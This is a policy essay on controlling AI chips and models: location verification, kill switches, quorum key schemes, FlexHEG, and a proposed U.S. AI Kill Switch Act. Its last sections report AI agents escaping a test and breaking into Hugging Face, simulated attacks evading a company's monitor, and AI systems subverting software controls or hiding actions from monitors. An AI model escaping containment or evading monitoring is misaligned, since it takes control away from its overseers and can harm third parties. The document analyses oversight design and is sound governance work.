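Attestation can show which chip is replying and whether anyone has altered its firmware, but not where the chip is. In NVIDIA's version, the GPU signs measurements of its firmware and settings with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA says an online service then compares the measurements with the expected values for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

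A regulator can also send an inspector, which requires no software on the chip. Rehman objects that audits in the committee version of the Chip Security Act need only be "periodic", not random, so a smuggler who knew the date could bring the chips back or hide other incriminating evidence before the auditors arrived.

CSET compared these approaches with several others in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, as its researcher Jacob Feldgoise explained to Tavenner. The researchers found that only delay checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. GPS, video inspections, mailing chips in for inspection and inventory software all fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

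### Would the chip keep computing?

One way to test whether a design could shut down a fleet is to check whether a chip keeps computing in two cases. In the first, the organization that checks the chips suddenly disappears, which covers outages, cut cables and canceled budgets. In the second, the organization is still operating but rejects the chip, which covers mistakes, stolen keys and hostile governments.

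| Design | If the verifier vanishes | If the verifier rejects the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Keeps computing | Stops when the command arrives |
| Expiring license | Stops when the license runs out | Stops when the license runs out |
| Geofencing | Stops or loses functions if it needs outside confirmation of its location | Stops or loses functions |
| Delay-based location check | Keeps computing | Keeps computing |
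| Attestation reported to the owner | Keeps computing | Keeps computing |
| Attestation that customers require before using a chip | Can compute, but those customers send no new work | Can compute, but those customers send no new work |
| On-site inspection | Keeps computing | Keeps computing |

Geofencing limits what a chip does outside approved boundaries, so it belongs with kill switches and licenses, though it often appears on lists of tracking methods. For example, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists it beside GPS and delay checks.

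The Action Fund argues that delay checks pass the test because a chip moved to another country would keep working as before. That is true of the method it describes, but a small code change could make it false. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, the toughest option in the Chip Security Act would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. An outage does no harm if the chip starts work without waiting for a reply. If it must wait, it effectively needs a license, and every chip that restarts during an outage will stay off.

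A programmer could cause this accidentally by forgetting to limit how long the software waits. Buyers could check for the fault by disconnecting a few chips from the verifier, restarting them and seeing whether they still run. They would have to repeat the test after every update. They should also test what happens when the verifier returns a rejection, since that may trigger different code.

### Can NVIDIA's tool change anything?

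The largest system of this kind is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that NVIDIA announced in December 2025 for monitoring data-center GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends information about temperature, power use, errors and activity to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs.

In its first post about the service, NVIDIA wrote that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations." When the service became generally available in 2026, NVIDIA described the agent as "read-only" and said it would not change the configuration of the server it runs on. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so outsiders can check these claims, and provides instructions for uninstalling the agent.

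TechSpot goes further and writes that NVIDIA has no technical way to deactivate chips it finds in forbidden places. That is true of Fleet Intelligence, but it is too broad a claim about NVIDIA as a whole because the company can sign firmware for its chips.

The published code also covers only the agent. An owner can see what information leaves the building, but NVIDIA's service determines whether a chip passes attestation.

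It is less clear how the tool establishes location. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, wrote that NVIDIA had demonstrated a location feature privately but had not formally confirmed that the software could determine where a chip was. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* described an optional check that would compare a chip's response time with a table of expected times. NVIDIA's post about the finished service does not mention this check. It describes customers enrolling servers in zones by location. If that were the only method, the regulator would have to take the customer's word for where the chips are.

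According to the same post, attestation is available only on NVIDIA's two newer chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, on which others have demonstrated delay checks, belongs to the older Hopper generation, so Fleet Intelligence can monitor its health but cannot use attestation to prove which chip is reporting.

### From optional to compulsory

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The neoclouds will use it to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

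The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that Bloomberg sees the new policy as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The company was under pressure at the time. Three days later, senators from both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

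The announcement also bears on the dispute over whether tracking is feasible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) recounts Congressman Bill Foster's description of NVIDIA's private assurances, which comes from a November 12 article in MIT Technology Review. The magazine thought the assurances went further than anything the company had said in public. The gap may be smaller than the magazine suggested, because AI Frontiers had already reported that NVIDIA acknowledged a system for sending limited data, including location, was technically feasible.

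A system that is easy to build can still be easy to cheat. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Foster's account doesn't establish whether it could, either.

The penalty for refusing to use the tool appears to be commercial. Cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A company that uninstalled the agent would still have working chips but might have trouble buying more. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers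 get approval for GPUs.

Owners lose some protection when a tool becomes compulsory, even if the tool cannot change anything. When the agent was optional, a neocloud that distrusted a new version could remove it. Now it may have to choose between running software it distrusts and losing its supplier.

### Faults in the reporting software

Software that monitors a whole server usually needs more access to it than an ordinary program has, and one company supplies the updates. CrowdStrike's Falcon was also monitoring software, and the file behind the 2024 crash was only meant to collect information. Even if its makers intend software only to read data, a bug in it can still stop the machine.

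The Action Fund answers that location checks would use the secure channels chip makers already use for attestation, and would run separately from the chip's main work, much as temperature monitoring does. This is a fair reply to the fear of a new backdoor, but it does not rule out bugs, since Falcon also ran separately from its customers' work.

A better safeguard is the way owners install Fleet Intelligence. They add the agent as an ordinary software package and can try a new version on a few servers first, which CrowdStrike's customers could not do in 2024. If the agent fails but the server still starts, an owner may also be able to remove the agent and keep using the server.

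Delay checks built into firmware would be harder to remove. AI Frontiers reports that NVIDIA would need to issue a firmware update to let its chips communicate with landmark servers. Petrie told AI Frontiers that this would not take much work. However, a faulty firmware update could disable a chip in a way that a faulty program on the server normally could not.

### When customers insist on a passing result

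Some customers use attestation to protect their data. A bank renting GPUs from a cloud company might refuse to send its data until the chip proves that it has not been tampered with. This is sensible, but the bank's work then depends on the service that checks the proof.

Suppose 20% of a cloud company's chips serve customers who require a check at the start of each job, and jobs last ten hours. If the checking service goes down for two hours, about a fifth of those jobs finish and no new ones can start, leaving roughly 4% of the company's chips idle. If the outage lasts longer than ten hours, the full 20% are idle. The chips still work, and the owner could offer them to customers who don't require a check.

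A mistake in the list of expected values could have a similar effect without an outage. If NVIDIA published the wrong values for one firmware version, every chip running that version would fail the check at once. An owner who saw 50,000 failures in the same minute would probably suspect the list, but an automatic system that assigned work only to chips that passed would stop using the failed chips.

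Supporters can reply that the customer chooses this dependency and can remove it. During an outage, the bank could decide to trust chips that passed yesterday, or it could keep its own copy of the expected values and check the chips itself. If a law required every AI company to use only chips that had passed an official check that day, neither option would be available, and the check would work like a one-day license.

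### A false report of smuggling

Delay checks tend to produce errors in groups, because all the chips in a data center share the same connections. If someone cuts a cable and traffic takes a longer route, every chip there will seem to have moved farther away at once. A landmark server with a faulty clock would also get the wrong distance for every chip it checked.

Even a fairly accurate check would produce many false alarms if smuggling were rare. If one data center in 1,000 had sent its chips to a forbidden country, a check that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

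This is why CSET wants inspectors to investigate suspicious results before anyone acts on them. The Action Fund says companies would receive the location data and would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A person would therefore have to decide to act before a wrong result could do any damage. An automatic kill switch would lack this important protection.

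People under political pressure may still decide badly. A chip maker under investigation might cut off support for a customer as soon as a check failed, but most of the damage would come slowly. If 5% of a data center's chips broke each year and the maker refused to replace them, the data center would lose a little over 1% of its chips in three months. The owner would have time to invite an inspector or go to court.

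An order to the data center's customers would work much faster. If a government told them to stop sending work to a flagged company, the company's chips could be idle within hours. Governments can already do this with sanctions, but a daily list of suspects would make it easier and more tempting.

### A map of the world's AI chips

A verification system would also create records of where chips are. CSET recommends that a single organization be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and checking that it is there, even after the chip changes hands. This makes sense for catching smugglers, who exploit gaps in the paperwork, but it would also put the chips' locations in a single list. That list would be useful to a government planning to sabotage a rival's AI project by cyberattack or missile.

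The Action Fund replies that companies already collect more revealing information than a location accurate to 50 miles. It points out that power-use records can reveal when a company is training a model, and that NVIDIA promotes this kind of monitoring to its customers. It also expects the location data to stay with companies, without a live feed to the government. CSET's proposal only partly fits that expectation, because CSET suggests that an independent organization certified by the government run the servers, so that chip makers do not police their own sales.

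The largest data centers are hard to hide, so a leaked list of locations would reveal more about smaller ones. Stealing the list would not stop any chips, but the leak would be harder to fix than a stolen key because owners cannot easily move a data center.

### Could a later update add an off switch?

A chip that only reports information could later receive firmware that can disable it. Petrie's licensing scheme, for example, would be added to existing chips through a firmware update, as delay checks would. The kill-switch clause in one House version of the Chip Security Act would not prevent this, because it only clarifies that the law does not require a kill switch.

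Supporters can fairly answer that this danger already exists, so rejecting location checks would not remove it.

Verification checks would still make a disabling update easier to use. They would show the authority which chips to disable, and O'Gara and colleagues themselves suggest that reliable location reports could help with "deactivating" chips in countries under export controls. Compulsory reporting could also get owners used to installing whatever firmware the maker sends, which would weaken their present freedom to refuse an update.

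A law could require location reports while leaving owners to decide which firmware to run. Some smugglers would then keep old firmware that could not respond to a landmark server. A regulator could treat a missing response as a reason to inspect. Inspections would be slower than forcing an update, but they would not give anyone a way to stop the chips.

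## Can a disable function be built so that its failure stays local?

Some governments may want the power to stop chips anyway, and designers have suggested several ways to limit the damage if it went wrong. These limits barely interfere with disabling a few thousand smuggled chips, but they make it much harder to halt AI development everywhere, because that requires the wide reach they take away.

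### How many key holders should have to agree?

Under a quorum rule, a chip accepts a command or license only if several independent key holders have approved it. Petrie recommends such a rule as a defense against key theft. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the interim report on the FlexHEG chips for international agreements, proposes requiring a quorum for every change to the chips' rules, so that no country could impose restrictions alone.

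Suppose five organizations each hold a key, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing control of it to an attacker. If one designated organization could stop the chips alone, the risk of misuse would be 5%. If stopping the chips instead requires any three of the five keys, there are ten possible combinations of three, so the chance that an attacker captures exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances of capturing four or five brings the total to about 0.12%, or roughly 1 in 860.

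Key holders may also be unable to sign when needed, perhaps because of a war, a strike or a broken device. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable, too few can sign under a 3-of-5 rule about 0.12% of the time. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a single missing holder prevents signing, which happens about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

| Keys required | Chance that attackers can sign | Chance that the real holders cannot |
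|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

With a kill switch, the last column is the chance that chips keep running when the authority wants them to stop. With expiring licenses, it is the chance that nobody can renew them, in which case the chips eventually stop. A stricter quorum therefore makes a mass shutdown less likely with a kill switch but more likely with licenses.

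Long licenses reduce this danger if a device breaks, because the holders have weeks to repair it. They help less if a key holder refuses to sign. Under a 5-of-5 rule, one government could stop everyone's chips by not signing, while under a 3-of-5 rule it would need two others to refuse too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes a looser rule that accepts a license from any one of several governments. The chips would then stop only if every government failed to sign, but any one of them could keep its own laboratories running through a halt that the others supported.

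The figures also assume that the key holders fail independently. If all five used the same kind of tamper-resistant device, and there were a 1% chance that a flaw exposed all of them, the risk of misuse under the 3-of-5 rule would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Five agencies of one government would also be poor key holders, since the same leader could give orders to all five. Requiring a quorum for stop commands also achieves little if the chip maker can still sign new firmware alone.

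### Separate keys for separate groups of chips

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. Twenty keys for a million chips would limit each theft to 50,000 chips, but would make a theft more likely. If each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft is 18%, compared with 1% for a single key. The average number of chips exposed stays at 10,000 a year, but the chance of losing the whole million to key theft falls from 1% to practically zero.

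The damage from a theft depends on how the authority divides the chips. If every data center had a mixture of all twenty groups, one theft could stop 5% of the chips in each of them, which might be enough to interrupt every large training run. Dividing the chips by site or region would concentrate the damage in a few places. It would also let countries hold the keys to their own chips.

Separate keys only help if they are stored and guarded separately. Keeping twenty keys in one vault would protect against the theft of a single key but not against a dishonest guard or a fire.

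For an emergency halt, the authority would have to use all twenty keys. If each had a 5% chance of being unavailable, all twenty would work only 36% of the time, and on average 50,000 chips would keep running. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that a leading model has about twice that many H100s behind it.

### Daily limits and waiting periods

A daily limit on how many chips can be stopped has to apply where the authority signs its commands, because a chip has no information about how many others have stopped. The authority could keep its key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key, and program it to sign at most 1,000 stop commands a day, each for one chip. An intruder who took over the authority's computers could then stop at most 1,000 chips before the next day. The limit would fail if the intruder extracted the key or reprogrammed the module.

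A waiting period would give the owner notice. The chip could report that it had received a stop command and then keep working for three days, during which a lawful owner could ask the authority to cancel the order. More people could safely hold the power to cancel than the power to stop, because a thief with a cancellation key could only keep chips running. But a smuggler would get the same notice, and the countdown would have to work even if the smuggler switched the chip off.

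These limits suit export enforcement. With both in place, an authority could stop the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case within six days. Stopping a laboratory's 100,000 chips would take more than three months, and stopping a million would take almost three years.

The authority could keep an emergency exception that removed both limits. But anyone who gained control of it would have an unlimited kill switch, so the exception would need at least as much protection as a design with no limits.

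### Slowing or restricting chips

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) criticizes full-chip shutdown as a single point of failure that also stops harmless work. Ma and Forzani propose circuits that would slow a GPU by restricting its use of its memory. They tested this approach on a simulated NVIDIA A100 during two stages of a chatbot's work, reading the user's message and writing the reply.

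The chip's main shared cache is a small, fast memory for data the chip will soon need again. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its normal size slowed the reading stage by up to 80% but hardly affected writing. Making it take eight times as long to respond slowed writing by 80% but hardly affected reading. The chip settled at its new speed in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the extra circuitry was negligible.

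Slowing chips is meant to slow a dangerous AI model while people investigate it. This limits how much speed each chip loses, but not how many chips an attacker can reach, because the order would still depend on a key or another trusted trigger. Someone who stole the key could cut the whole fleet to a fifth of its speed. Owners could at least choose what to keep running, so a cloud company might give a hospital's software priority over its own research. An operator could also make up for the lost speed by using more chips.

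Another approach is to restrict the kind of work a chip can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes basic rules that would always allow some safe work without a license, and compares them to a "bill of rights". A chip could still work in a small group with slow outside connections, or run models that authorities had signed as safe. If authorities signed the most popular models, most chips serving customers might not need a license.

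This is one of the few limits that might not weaken an emergency halt much, since the halt is mainly meant to stop new and more dangerous models. But the approvals would be permanent, and people may approve a model before discovering that it is dangerous. No one could reliably force owners to update the basic rules either, so a mistake in them might last as long as the chips.

### Repairing chips in person

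A shutdown is less harmful if a technician can end it without the network. The chip could, for example, accept trusted firmware through a port that only someone at the machine can use. A remote attacker could not then block the repair, though the work would be slow in a large data center.

Smugglers have physical access to their chips too, so designers would have to let a technician repair the firmware without granting unlimited permission to compute. They could let a chip run for a few days after a repair, but a smuggler could use that allowance repeatedly unless the chip kept a secure count of its uses.

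Requiring physical presence can also protect against permanent bricking. FlexHEG would put each chip in an enclosure that, if somebody breaks in, erases the chip's secrets and could also brick it. In the 2025 version, this tamper response is separate from the programmable processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. A thief who stole every key might halt the chips but could not use the tamper response to destroy them.

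A defect could still destroy many chips at once. In the 2024 version, a battery keeps the tamper sensors working when the chip has no outside power. If the battery fails too, the tamper response triggers and destroys the chip. A bad batch of batteries might go unnoticed until a long power cut, which would destroy every chip with a dead battery. An operator would want very good battery monitoring before buying 100,000 such chips.

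The 2024 report leaves for future work how chips could recover from a bad firmware update without weakening security. That is a serious gap, because the report also suggests that chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working.

### Varied designs that outsiders can inspect

Petrie and colleagues suggest putting three security processors from different manufacturers in each FlexHEG device and having them vote. If each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly voting to stop the chip, the chance of a false stop would be about 3% when one vote is enough and about 0.03% when two are required. But all three would run the same instructions, so an error in those instructions could make them all vote wrongly.

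Using different designs in different chips would do more to keep a failure local than putting several designs in every chip. If every chip contains several kinds of security block, as Petrie proposes, a flaw in one kind could stop the whole fleet. If a maker instead put each of four designs in a different quarter of its chips, a flaw in one design would stop only that quarter. The maker would have to test and repair four designs, though, and smugglers would look for chips with the weakest one.

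FlexHEG's other main safeguard is its open-source design. Experts could compare randomly selected chips with the published plans, and owners could build each update from published code. This would make it hard to hide a kill switch, as China's regulator accused NVIDIA of doing. It would also help outsiders find mistakes, though attackers could study the same code. Openness would not stop a quorum of governments from approving a bad rule.

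*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 design goals, including no backdoors for control, few false alarms, and updates only when enough stakeholders approve. A chip that met them all would answer many of the critics' objections. But Ansari says on-chip metering, the kind of mechanism FlexHEG relies on, still needs research and development, and describes FlexHEG's enclosed processor as a single point of failure.

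The FlexHEG designers have become more cautious about enforcement. Their original idea was that chips would enforce international rules automatically and refuse any later update that added a backdoor or made them report to an authority. In the 2025 report, they concluded that this was probably not feasible, at least in early versions, partly because programmers would need to define a "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognize one in code nobody had written yet. They now think the best way to keep the spirit of the original idea is probably to use the chips for verification, without forced updates.

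Another possible approach is "binding commitments", in which owners agree to put their own chips under a rule for a fixed time. For example, two countries could each promise not to train models above a certain size for six months. Neither would need the power to stop the other's chips, but a fault in the shared rule could still affect both.

### Why an emergency halt is harder to contain

Anyone who can quickly halt all AI development can also halt it for bad reasons, and may be able to stop ordinary computing too. Every extra key holder, separate key or day of delay reduces this risk, but also gives a dangerous project more chances to continue.

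Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for accepting some of the danger. They cite a forecast that leading laboratories could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028, and say governments should prevent the riskiest training runs rather than try to control the models afterward. Their "Pause Button" could include hardware that shuts down very large clusters automatically or lets someone do so remotely.

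Critics object that such a system would concentrate power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse", and proposes requiring several major states to approve every rule. The 2024 report adds that if governments came to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology, they would try to control it anyway, perhaps by letting only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and requiring them to monitor their customers. This is a good argument for FlexHEG over cruder controls, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the danger from AI is too small to justify either.

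The Pause Button is narrower than a switch for all chips, because it would apply only to training above a threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ calculations as one possible threshold. How much this protects everyone else depends on whether the chips themselves or only the authority's policy would enforce the restriction. If the chips could block only large training runs, a thief with the key could stop those runs but not a hospital's software. If the chips responded to any stop command and only policy restricted its use, the thief could ignore the policy and stop the hospital's software too.

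An automatic limit might make a stop command unnecessary. But Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold outdated, so they want regulators to be able to revise it quickly. Changing the threshold inside the chips would require an update channel, which someone could take over or misuse.

Hardware also takes years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If one started in early 2027, the new chips would replace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance can still be effective in the meantime if it covers new chips as they enter the market. That may be true for accountability, but an emergency halt would miss the older chips.

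### Switches that stay with the operator

Operators can already stop an AI system without special chips by cutting the power, disconnecting the network or shutting down the software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a powerful system may run on many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

Cutting the power is the surest way to stop a machine, but it also stops everything else running there, and a large data center that suddenly cut its power could disturb the grid. Disconnecting the network leaves the machines on, so investigators can examine them, but a model inside could keep working. Stopping the software is more precise, but according to Ma and Forzani, an AI system with enough access to the computer might subvert software controls.

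Companies are mostly working on software controls. OpenAI changed its procedures after its AI agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behavior, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI can stop when in doubt because a mistaken pause affects only its own systems. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account.

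These tools depend on someone noticing the problem. Axios describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring in which half of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials. A government with a kill switch would face the same difficulty, probably with less information than the company running the model.

When the operator holds the switch, a failure normally stays within one company. It can still be large, because five companies own most of the world's AI computing. It could also affect many smaller firms at once if they buy the same shutdown software. The switch is also useless if the operator does not want to shut down, which is a more basic limitation.

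### The AI Kill Switch Act

A law can order an operator to stop without building anything into the chips. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, takes this approach. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. As of late November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

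The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Each company would have to keep the ability to stop its system from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after certain incidents, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

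This arrangement avoids the shared key. An intruder in Homeland Security's computers could not stop a model directly, because an order would go to people at the company, who could call the department to verify it. Each company would build its own switch, so a flaw in one would not necessarily affect the others. The chips would also keep working, and the bill suggests moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

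Under the bill, the government could still issue a bad order. One department could order several companies to shut down their models on the same day, and because of the revenue test, the bill covers companies whose models many people probably use. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that the Trump administration would make the decision. An intruder or insider could also misuse the shutdown system that the bill would require each company to maintain.

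The order takes effect without a waiting period. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

The conditions for an order are looser than the sponsors' description suggests. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes the bill's "loss-of-control scenario" as a risky action that the developer did not intend. Under the bill's definition, a system that pursues any unintended goal outside a test could qualify. Hiding an action from a monitoring system would also count, even if the action did no damage. The department's response would have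 to be proportionate, which should rule out a full shutdown for a trivial incident, but officials would decide what is proportionate first and courts would review that decision later.

The bill is narrow in other ways. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, which began in a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. It also does not cover a company that develops a powerful model without offering it to anyone else. It therefore could not achieve Al Ramiah and colleagues' goal of stopping a dangerous model before it exists.

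The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules for companies, but it does not repeat that requirement in the section on emergency orders, where a mistake would do the most damage.
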